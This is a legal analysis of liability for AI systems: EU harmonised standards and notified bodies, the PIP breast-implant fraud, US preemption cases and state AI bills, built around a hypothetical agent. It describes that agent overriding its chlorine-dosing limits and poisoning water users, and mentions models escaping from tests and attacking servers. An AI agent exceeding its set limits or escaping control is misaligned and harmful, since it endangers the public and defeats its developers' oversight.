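AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the procedure in those laws. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43 of the AI Act, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until those exist, it will need the notified body even if it has followed every standard for the rest of the product.

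A provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A developer that updates its models every few months therefore has good reason to describe future changes early and broadly.

### One standard so far, and more time

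The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists EN 18286, on quality management, as finished and the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment as drafts. On 19 October the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited EN 18286, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

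The legal effect of following EN 18286 is not entirely clear. The standard covers how a provider organizes its work, which is the subject of Article 17. But Article 17 is in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the main presumption in Article 40(1) mentions only Section 2. The 2026 amendments added a sentence to Article 40(2) that refers to a presumption covering both sections, but they did not change Article 40(1). A company that follows EN 18286 can argue that lawmakers plainly intended it to benefit from the presumption, but the point is not settled. Even if the presumption applies, following a standard on how a company organizes its work does not establish that its chlorine-dosing agent is safe.

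To speed up their work, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that AI standards could skip the final vote if the earlier public consultation went well. Comments from that consultation would then be held for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A first edition could therefore create a presumption before experts' objections to it had been answered. The Commission does review each standard first, though, and could refuse to cite it.

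The delays also led the EU to postpone the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance, and to member states' delay in setting up national authorities.

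The postponement gives a company that hopes to rely on standards more time, but the new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. Northmere would then have to prove compliance without a standard, unless the Commission had adopted common specifications. A sensible provider would keep its own evidence for each requirement now and match it to the standards as they appear. The drafts are a useful guide to what the standards will probably require, but following a draft creates no presumption of conformity.

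A company can also postpone the new duties by selling early. If it lawfully sells a hiring tool in November 2027, before the rules begin, it can generally keep selling the same design without further certification until it makes a significant change. This may encourage companies to launch products before the deadline, or to put off redesigning them even if the new design would be safer.

According to the FAQ, the standards in preparation focus on high-risk systems, so providers of general-purpose AI models still have none to rely on.

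### The implants that kept their certificate

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company founded in 1991, sold silicone breast implants around the world. Around 2000 its managers began filling some of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel that safety standards required. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, PIP hid the switch by keeping its large purchases of industrial gel out of its business records and falsifying invoices to make it look as if it had bought the expected amount of medical gel.

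PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. EU law required TÜV to inspect PIP's quality system and the design file for the implants, and to check that PIP kept to the system. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV carried out eight assessments at the factory, and PIP passed all of them. TÜV announced every visit in advance, and it never audited the business records or physically inspected an implant. PIP could therefore pass by presenting a proper quality system and a design file for a product it often didn't make.

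French regulators received a tip in 2009, and criminal investigators uncovered the fraud the following year. PIP went bankrupt and its managers went to prison. By then hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. PIP had mixed the two gels at random, so a woman could find out which gel she had only by having the implants removed. The EU Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, but a claim against a bankrupt company was worth little, so many victims sued TÜV instead.

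One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received her implants in 2008 and asked for €40,000. An appeal court rejected her claim partly because it thought TÜV had acted for the manufacturer and owed patients nothing. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU Court of Justice what a notified body must do and for whom.

In *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) (*Schmitt*), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But it must act with "all due diligence", and if it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take the necessary steps. The Court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but the EU directive itself gives patients no right to damages. *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*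 (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that the Court left liability to national law.

Schmitt lost in June 2017, when the German court found that TÜV had not broken any of its duties, because nothing in her case showed that it knew or should have known of the fraud before her operation. In February 2020, in a health insurer's case against TÜV, the same court accepted that a notified body can owe damages if it breaks the rules that protect patients, and sent the case back to a lower court to examine the facts.

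French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 a court in Toulon held TÜV liable to 1,599 victims and awarded each of them about €3,000 as a first payment. It thought TÜV should have used its powers more effectively and reacted when American regulators found problems at PIP in 2000. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. It reasoned that TÜV had no duty to inspect implants and could not have been expected to see through such a cunning fraud. In January 2017 the Toulon court again held TÜV liable, this time in a case with more than 20,000 victims. France's highest court set aside the Aix ruling in October 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent.

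Under these cases, a notified body must act on warning signs but has no general duty to look for them, so by examining less, it also learns less that could make it liable. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen think announced inspections were very unlikely to expose a fraud like PIP's. In their view, certification is not meant to detect fraud and works largely when companies are willing to follow the rules.

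The EU tightened the rules for medical devices in 2017, and notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years. The AI Act's equivalent rules, in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, give a notified body more access to the product than TÜV ever used. The body examines the quality system and the technical documentation, can see the training and test data, and must run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. Annex VII calls for periodic audits but does not mention unannounced ones.

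None of this would apply to Northmere's agent, which needs no notified body. If someone at Northmere changed "four in 200" to "none in 200" before the agent went on sale, no outsider would have to compare the document with the original test records. An authority could still demand those records later, but it would need a reason to look, such as the tip in PIP's case, which came about nine years after the fraud began.

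### Private bodies that write public rules

Critics of this system object to weak inspections, but their more basic complaint is that private organizations write standards that work much like laws, though no elected body has voted on them. The standards are voluntary, but a company that departs from them loses the presumption of conformity.

The Court of Justice has partly agreed. In *James Elliott* it held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, and that the Court can therefore interpret it. It based this partly on the Commission's role in requesting, supervising and publishing such standards. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two nonprofits asked for free copies of four standards on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards bodies hold copyright and charge for copies. The Court overturned the refusal because people have an overriding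 interest in access to rules that form part of EU law.

Standards are still sold despite that ruling, and Luxembourg's July 2026 data sheet directs readers to an online shop for the AI standards. Sales revenue matters to the standards bodies. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act implementation risks* (2024) listed the ruling among several threats to the presumption of conformity.

Making the standards free to read would not change who writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors business lobbying, asked the Commission about the transparency rules for the committee drafting the AI standards and the range of experts on it. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman about how the committee operates. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development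 of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Defenders reply that regulators lack the technical knowledge to write the standards themselves. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains that lawmakers deliberately kept the Act's high-risk requirements abstract and left the details to standards drafted by industry experts. An official in Brussels probably can't say which simulated jobs would reveal that an agent overrides dosing limits, and a statute that listed them would soon be out of date.

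This is a good argument for letting engineers design the tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide what result is good enough. Whether four overrides in 200 are acceptable at a waterworks, or how much more often a hiring tool may wrongly reject one group than another, depends on how much risk the public should bear, and engineers have no special authority on that question. Commission officials attend the drafting meetings only as observers. The Commission's power to write common specifications also suggests it could find the expertise if it had to, as it did when it brought in independent experts to draft the Code of Practice.

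The AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an "acceptable" remaining risk, so a standard will have to set the pass mark or leave it to the company. The EU could instead have public officials set the pass mark and let standards bodies choose the tests.

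## What compliance is worth when injured people sue

A company that follows every standard and files every document can still lose a lawsuit to someone its product has injured. In most American cases, the jury weighs compliance along with the other evidence. Compliance ends the lawsuit in only a few fields, chiefly where a federal agency has approved the product and the maker may not change it on its own. In the EU, a product liability law that applies from 9 December 2026 excuses a compliant company only if the legal requirements caused the defect.

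### Why obeying the law is not enough

Under negligence rules like California's, breaking a safety statute counts for much more than obeying one. The American Law Institute's summaries of tort law treat product liability the same way. The issue there is usually whether the product was defective, and under the summaries a product that violates a safety statute is defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce, but it may be defective even if it complies.

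Whether an AI agent counts as a product is less certain. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that the Institute's product rules cover "tangible personal property", which describes software poorly. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a Character.AI chatbot go ahead. Reyes can sue for negligence either way.

A 1932 tugboat case is the classic case on how much weight a court should give to accepted practice. In March 1928 the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed forecasts that should have sent them into shelter, where four other tows had gone. Although only one company regularly fitted its tugs with radios, the appeal court held the tugs liable, in an opinion that Whitney reproduces in *The T.J. Hooper*.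 The court reasoned that a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required".

That case was about custom, and a legislature has an authority that tug owners lack. But a legislature that sets a minimum usually hasn't decided that the minimum is always enough. Driving 55 miles an hour in thick fog can be careless even where the speed limit is 55. Lawmakers write statutes in advance for a whole industry, whereas a company knows its own product and learns about new dangers first. Suppose a statute required Northmere to test its agent for overridden limits before release. The lawmakers who wrote it would not have decided what the company should do after four overrides. But if Northmere had skipped the tests, it would have done something they had specifically prohibited.

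Under the Institute's rules, a company is not negligent for omitting a precaution that a statute forbids. Under the commentary on its product rules, compliance can also settle the matter in exceptional cases, where the safety standard is recent, addresses the specific issue in dispute and came from a thorough, expert process.

Some states give compliance more weight by statute. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard that governed the risk in question. A plaintiff can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. The Texas rule is of little use to AI developers until there are mandatory federal standards for their models.

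### A catheter and a nausea drug

Compliance can bar a claim completely if federal law "preempts", or displaces, the state law under which the injured person sues. Congress can state in a statute that federal law preempts state law, and courts can also infer preemption, for example when a company cannot obey both. Within 13 months, the Supreme Court reached opposite results in two cases about products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved.

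In 1996, a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during an operation. His doctor had inflated it to ten atmospheres, although the label gave a limit of eight and advised against using it in arteries like his. Riegel survived after emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, labeling and manufacture. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Medtronic by eight votes to one. A 1976 statute bars states from subjecting medical devices to safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, and the Court held that a jury's verdict under state tort law would impose such a requirement.

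Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with the nausea drug Phenergan in April 2000. The drug causes gangrene if it enters an artery. An intravenous drip almost eliminates that risk, but the clinic had injected the drug directly, a method called "IV push". The label warned about the drug entering an artery but not specifically about IV push. The trial judge told the jury that it could consider the compliance of the drug's maker, Wyeth, with FDA requirements, but that compliance did not prove the warnings adequate. The jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the judge reduced to reflect an earlier settlement. Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of its label should have prevented the lawsuit, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

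Much of the difference comes from the two statutes, because Congress wrote a preemption clause for medical devices and none for prescription drugs. But the Court also relied on how closely the FDA had examined the issue. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for full approval of a device, and Medtronic's catheter had gone through that process. Most new high-risk devices took an easier route, in which the maker shows only that a device is substantially equivalent to an older one. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave full approval to 32. The Court had held in 1996 that such clearance did not block lawsuits, because the process tested for equivalence, not safety.

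The FDA had reviewed Phenergan many times since 1955 and had approved its label. Yet the trial court found no evidence that the agency or the company had given "more than passing attention" to the choice between a drip and IV push, the method that injured Levine.

Responsibility for updating the warning mattered just as much. Medtronic needed the FDA's permission for any change to its catheter's design or label that affected safety. Wyeth could strengthen a warning as soon as it applied for approval. At least 20 similar amputations had occurred before Levine's injury. The Court added that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers knew more about their drugs than the agency did, especially after the drugs went on sale.

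A drug company can still win by showing that the FDA would have refused the stronger warning. Under *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), it must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the agency said it would not approve the change. A company that withheld its worst data would fail this test. Patients injured by devices have less help from the courts when a company deceives the FDA. Under *Buckman* (2001), they generally can't sue over the deception, because punishing it is the agency's job.

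A patient injured by an FDA-approved device can still sue under state law if the maker broke the FDA's rules, for example by departing from the approved design. But Justice Ginsburg, the sole dissenter in *Riegel*, objected that this exception did not help people injured by a device that met every federal requirement and turned out to be unsafe.

### The Roundup case

In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Riegel* to pesticide labels in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Court threw out the failure-to-warn claim by seven votes to two. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label and repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer. Monsanto could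 not add a cancer warning without the agency's approval, and the pesticide statute has a preemption clause much like the one for medical devices.

The ruling does not settle how closely a regulator must have examined a risk for the defense to apply. According to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims*, some of the opinion suggests that every attempt to add to an approved label must fail, while other parts rely heavily on the EPA's study of this particular risk. The firm expects that the strength of the defense may depend on how thorough and specific the agency's review was. Durnell's lawyer had told the justices that the FDA gets "a lot more rigorous, upfront data" than the EPA, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026). If he was right, the Court has extended the protection to companies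 whose regulator gets less rigorous upfront data than the FDA does.

Durnell also argued that an approved label can fall behind the science. The Court replied that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, and that the EPA must review each pesticide every 15 years and can demand more data or change a label at any time. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought that federal law already required any necessary warning on the label and that Missouri required nothing more. She noted that the decision left Durnell with no remedy.

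Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects other industries with similar approval systems and preemption clauses to rely on the ruling. AI developers don't have such a system. Nobody approved Northmere's agent before release, and Northmere could have rewritten the agent's instructions or withdrawn it at any time without permission. Northmere is therefore in a weaker position than Wyeth, which at least had an approved label. A state legislature can write a defense into its liability law, as several AI bills propose, but a developer gets little help from *Riegel* or *Durnell* merely by filing a safety protocol.

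### What injured people gain in Europe on 9 December

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither law, but a correction in May 2026 fixed this. Earlier products stay under the 1985 law, which left unclear whether standalone software counted as a product.

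The new law lists software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. So does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand. If Northmere had built its agent on another developer's model and a defect in the model caused the poisoning, both companies could be liable. The law exempts free and open-source software only if someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity.

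A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after the product went on sale. It loses that defense if it still controls the product and the defect comes from its software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. The ability to send updates counts as control, so a developer that keeps updating its agents stays responsible for them long after the sale.

If the waterworks accident happened in Europe and the new law applied, Reyes would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Once she had presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, she could ask the court to make Northmere hand over relevant evidence, such as the records of the 200 simulated jobs. The court must limit the order to what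 is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

If Northmere refused to comply, the court would presume that the agent was defective. The court must make the same presumption if Reyes shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Adding chlorine beyond the agent's dosing limit may well count as an obvious malfunction. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if Reyes shows that what she is asking it to presume is likely, but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. Northmere could rebut any of these presumptions, but it would have to produce the evidence.

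The presumption that applies when a product breaks safety requirements will matter less for AI at first, because most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. Breaking a promise made under the Code of Practice would not trigger the presumption, because the Code is voluntary. But it might help Reyes persuade a court that the agent was unsafe.

The disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it is harder on a company that hides its records than on one that never made any. If Northmere had never counted the overrides, it would have no count to hand over. The AI Act's documentation rules will make it harder for companies to avoid keeping records, but a court would still have to decide whether failing to keep a document broke a requirement meant to prevent poisoning.

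### When the law itself caused the defect

The Directive has a very narrow compliance defense. A manufacturer must prove that the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". If a regulation required the agent to stop dosing immediately whenever an operator pressed a button, and the sudden stop let bacteria into the water, Northmere could use this defense. It cannot use it for the overrides, because no law required its agent to exceed a dosing limit.

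A company that follows a harmonised standard would probably not qualify for the defense, because it is free to meet the law's requirements in another way. If the standard allows a dangerous design, the company has still chosen that design. A court must consider safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, so compliance still has some value as evidence, much as it does before an American jury.

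Northmere's records would also weaken the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, because Northmere discovered the overrides before release and wrote them down. A manufacturer that proves this defense is not liable, though member states may remove it in some circumstances.

The Directive also forbids member states to let contracts or national law limit or exclude this liability to an injured person. So no EU country could pass a version of the Illinois bill that took away these claims. An American state has much more freedom to give developers immunity from its own tort law.

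### Late laws and an abandoned proposal

A directive needs a national law to put it into effect, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass one. Germany seems ready, since Nicolas (2026) wrote in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on 1 December that the new rules would cover apps, software and AI from 9 December. Austria is not ready, since Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that its draft was open for comment until 12 November and that the government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

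The delay could matter a great deal to a victim in Vienna, because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. An Austrian court would have to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allowed. If that was not enough, the victim could try to claim compensation from the Austrian state for implementing the Directive late.

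Even in countries that meet the deadline, only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will have to pay for harm to people but not for financial losses. Its example is JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent.

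The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped some of these people. It covered fault-based claims under national law, which can include claims for discrimination or lost money, against companies that use AI as well as those that make it. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, if the company refused, presumed that it had breached its duty of care. If a claimant proved certain breaches, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did. A job applicant turned down by a biased hiring tool might have needed both kinds of help, because the employer and the developer would hold almost all the evidence.

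The proposal would also have rewarded companies for keeping good records. In cases about high-risk systems, a company could have avoided the presumption of causation by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove causation without it. The Commission withdrew the proposal on 11 February 2025, according to Law360's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the EU Product Liability Directive)*. People with claims outside the product rules must now rely on each country's ordinary law of fault and evidence.

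The Product Liability Directive also leaves a gap for accidents during testing. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer whose model escaped from a test could use that defense, and a company whose servers the model attacked could not claim under the Directive even without it. Incidents like these have revived interest in separate AI liability rules, which Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Lawmakers are divided over bringing such rules back. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Green member argues that a dangerous product failure should not be called innovation.

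### Should compliance count for more?

Some American scholars have long wanted courts to give compliance more weight. Richard Ausness argued in *The Case for a "Strong" Regulatory Compliance Defense* (1996) that meeting federal product safety standards should generally protect a manufacturer, because agencies have more expertise than juries. Kip Viscusi and colleagues made an economic case for such a defense in *Deterring Inefficient Pharmaceutical Litigation* (1994). If the FDA has weighed a drug's benefits against its risks, the added threat of damages may keep useful drugs off the market.

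In *Riegel*, the U.S. Supreme Court similarly argued that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Northmere could make the same argument if its agent had kept the water safer in a hundred other towns.

Robert Rabin was more skeptical of a compliance defense in *Reassessing Regulatory Compliance* (2000). Agencies differ widely in how thoroughly they regulate, and lawsuits can uncover dangers that regulators missed. The Court agreed in *Wyeth* that lawsuits reveal unknown hazards and give companies a reason to disclose risks promptly. A broad defense would weaken that incentive and leave victims uncompensated, even when the regulator had made a mistake.

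Catherine Sharkey's *Products Liability Preemption* (2008) proposes that courts decide case by case whether compliance protects a company, by examining the agency's own records to see whether it considered the risk at issue. A company would be protected if the agency's experts had studied the danger and reached a decision, while juries would deal with dangers the agency had overlooked. This would also give companies a reason to show the regulator their worst results, since they would be protected only for risks the agency had considered.

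Regulators rarely know enough about AI for the strong defense to make sense. No American agency must approve a general-purpose model before release. The EU's AI Office receives Model Reports from signatories of the Code but does not approve the models, and in November it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been. The office may learn quickly, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has begun testing some models itself. But the office's scrutiny is still far less than that of the FDA, which spent 1,200 hours on a device that its maker could not then freely change.

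The speed of AI development makes the problem worse. A review every 15 years may be tolerable for a weedkiller whose formula stays the same, but AI developers replace their models every few months and can change a model's instructions or safeguards overnight. A regulator that fully understood an agent in March might know little about the version running in June. A defense based on the March review should therefore cover only the version and risks the regulator examined.

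Northmere's report left out the numbers, so no official could have decided that the agent was safe enough for waterworks. If a competent regulator had received and studied Northmere's test records, including the four overrides, and made that decision in writing, Ausness and Viscusi would have a strong argument against letting a jury revisit it, at least until the agent changed or new evidence appeared.

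## What American AI laws and bills offer in return for documents

American lawmakers have asked AI developers for similar documents, mostly safety protocols and summaries of tests, but have offered very different things in return. Colorado and Texas offered protection only against enforcement by the state attorney general. An Illinois bill would have barred damages for some disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, but it stalled in committee. Illinois then passed a different law, which requires documents and penalizes false ones.

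The table compares what each law or bill requires of a company, whose claims it weakens, and how the company can lose the protection. Under some of them, almost nothing a developer does after releasing a model ends the protection.

| Law or bill | What the company must do | Which liability shrinks | What loses the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act, presumption of reasonable care (repealed in May 2026) | Give customers and the public the required documents, and report discrimination it discovers | Liability to the attorney general | A missed requirement, or proof that the company was careless anyway |
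| Colorado's 2024 act, affirmative defense (repealed in May 2026) | Find and fix its own violation, and follow a recognized risk framework | Liability to the attorney general | Failure to prove any of these conditions |
| Texas's 2025 act (in force) | Find its own violation, for example by testing, or by internal review if it follows the NIST framework | Liability to the attorney general | Failure to find the violation itself |
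| Connecticut's bias-testing rule | Test for bias | Liability for discrimination, which testing may reduce but does not remove | No fixed condition; weak tests earn less credit |
| RISE Act (federal bill) | Publish a model card and specification, and warn professional users of known failures | Civil liability for errors when professionals use the product | Recklessness, deliberate misconduct or out-of-date documents |
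| California's SB 813 (bill, early version) | Obtain certification from an approved private body | Liability for personal injury and property damage | Loss of certification before the injury |
| Illinois's SB 3444 (bill) | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before release | All liability for "critical harms" | Intent or recklessness, or departing from the protocol before release |
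| Illinois's SB 315 (enacted in July 2026) | Publish reports and undergo audits | None | Does not apply; false statements bring penalties |
| White House memo of December 2026 | Volunteer information about cyber threats and incidents | Possibly liability to federal agencies, which have yet to propose rules | Agencies have yet to decide |

### Colorado and Texas

Colorado's act covered AI systems that make or strongly influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems. They also had to tell customers about each system's known limits, its training data and how it was tested for discrimination, and publish a statement on how they managed the risk. A developer that discovered its system had probably discriminated had to tell the attorney general within 90 days.

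In return, the act presumed that any developer meeting these requirements had taken reasonable care. The presumption would have added little to the state's burden, because only the attorney general could enforce the act and would normally have had to prove carelessness anyway. A similar presumption adds little to Reyes's burden for the same reason. The wording was also circular, because a developer earned the presumption by complying with a section that itself required reasonable care. A court would probably have read the condition as referring to the documents and reports, since otherwise the presumption would have had no effect.

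The separate affirmative defense was more useful, because a company could win with it even after the state had proved a violation. The company had to show that it had found and fixed the violation through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), internal review, or feedback it had encouraged from users. It also had to comply with recognized rules for managing AI risk. One way was to follow both ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary federal guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

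Suppose Northmere also sold a hiring tool, and its own testers found that the tool rejected too many older applicants. Northmere had a defense if it fixed the tool and could prove that it followed the required framework, but not if a journalist found the problem first, however good its paperwork was. This gave companies a reason to look for discrimination, and to write down what they found so they could prove when and how they had found it.

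The NIST framework was a weaker part of the bargain because it describes how an organization should identify, measure and manage risks but leaves the organization to decide how much risk to tolerate. Northmere could follow it carefully and still accept a fairly high rate of wrongful rejections.

Neither protection would have affected a rejected applicant who sued under ordinary discrimination law, because the act applied both only in cases brought by the attorney general and preserved people's existing claims. The protections were never tested. Colorado postponed the act's effective date from February to June 2026, then repealed the act in May before it took effect.

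Texas borrowed part of Colorado's defense for its own AI act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing or following state agencies' guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. A company that fully follows the NIST framework but learns of the violation from the attorney general doesn't qualify, although companies often describe the provision as a defense for following that framework.

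Colorado also required a company to cure the violation, while the Texas defense mentions only discovering it. A separate Texas provision gives a company 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general sends a notice. A violation that the company can't cure carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

Few developers are likely to need the Texas defense. The act mostly prohibits building or using AI with a bad purpose, such as intending to discriminate unlawfully or to incite people to harm themselves, so a developer that made an honest mistake hasn't broken those rules. A company that meant to discriminate would have trouble claiming that its red team discovered this, although one department of a large company might discover what another had intended. The waterworks accident would fall outside the act because Northmere never intended its agent to poison anyone.

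### Bias testing as a mitigating factor

Connecticut treats testing for bias as a mitigating factor. A company accused of discrimination can cite its tests to ask for more lenient treatment, but the tests don't defeat the claim by themselves.

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, take a similar approach but are more specific about testing. They make the quality, scope and recency of anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim, along with the results, the employer's response and any lack of testing. An employer that tested a hiring tool three years ago, found a problem and kept using the tool would get little help from its test report, which might even count against it.

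A flexible factor like this is harder to exploit than a checklist because a court can ask whether the tests were any good. However, it gives companies much less certainty. A lawyer could tell Northmere to test its hiring tool before every major update, but could not say how much the tests would reduce its liability.

### Immunity when professionals use AI

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors, but only when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. Suppose a doctor uses Northmere's diagnostic software and it misses a tumor. If Northmere met the bill's conditions, the patient could not recover damages from it. She could still sue the doctor, but a doctor who had reasonable grounds to trust the software might not have been negligent, in which case she would recover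 nothing from either.

To qualify, Northmere would have to publish a model card and a model specification, which sets out the main instructions that shape how the product behaves. It would also have to tell professional users about the product's known limits and failures, and which uses it suits. It could black out trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and it would have to justify each redaction. It would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. It would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or engaged in deliberate misconduct.

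Northmere has a further reason to warn doctors candidly, because doing so shifts blame to them as well as helping Northmere keep its immunity. If it tells doctors that the software misses one small tumor in ten, a doctor who relies on a clean scan without checking further looks more careless, and Northmere looks less so. Shifting blame this way is reasonable if the doctor can use the warning, but much less so if Northmere lists every failure it can think of in a 90-page document that no busy doctor will read.

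Reyes's case would probably fall outside the bill. Even if a licensed engineer had run the agent at the waterworks, Reyes drank the water as a member of the public and had not hired the engineer for professional advice.

California's SB 813 would have covered a wider range of accidents but required outside certification. The bill, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would let the attorney general approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", which would certify AI models much as the private bodies in Ball's proposal would. An early version gave a developer a defense against claims for personal injury or property damage if its model was certified when the injury happened.

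Under that version, Northmere's protection would have depended on how the certifier judged four overrides in 200 tests. Unlike readers of a published safety report, the certifier could have asked for the original records. But Northmere would have chosen the certifier, and TÜV's eight visits to the breast-implant factory show how little a private inspector may find. Under the bill, the attorney general would have supervised the certifiers, who could have lost their approval if they lost their independence or let their methods go out of date. An attorney general's office would need considerable technical skill to notice either problem.

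A certificate can also go out of date quickly because developers often change their models. A bill that protects "certified models" needs to specify which changes end the protection.

### The immunity in Illinois's SB 3444

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. It would protect only developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million in computing power. Under the bill, such a developer "shall not be held liable" for critical harms if it published two documents, followed one of them before release, and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

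The shield does not cover companies that buy and use the models. If Northmere's agent ran on Northmere's own frontier model and poisoned 400 people, the patients' lawyers would seek damages from the waterworks instead, which had bought the agent but knew much less than Northmere about its faults.

A critical harm must involve the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with the model's help, or from the model acting with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The second condition creates a strange incentive. Northmere would have a better claim to immunity if the agent at the waterworks worked alone, because requiring an operator to approve each dose might count as human intervention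 and put the case outside the immunity.

Because of the same condition, the immunity doesn't cover many disasters that criminals cause with AI. A hacker who used a model to do $2 billion of property damage would normally be intervening in what the model did, so the developer could still face a lawsuit. If the model did the same damage after escaping from its developer, the immunity could apply.

The first document is a safety and security protocol. Under the bill, it needs only to give a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, safeguards, cybersecurity, use of outside assessors and thresholds for considering a model dangerous, and to illustrate what the developer "may" do if a model reaches a threshold. The developer picks the thresholds, so it again has a reason to promise little.

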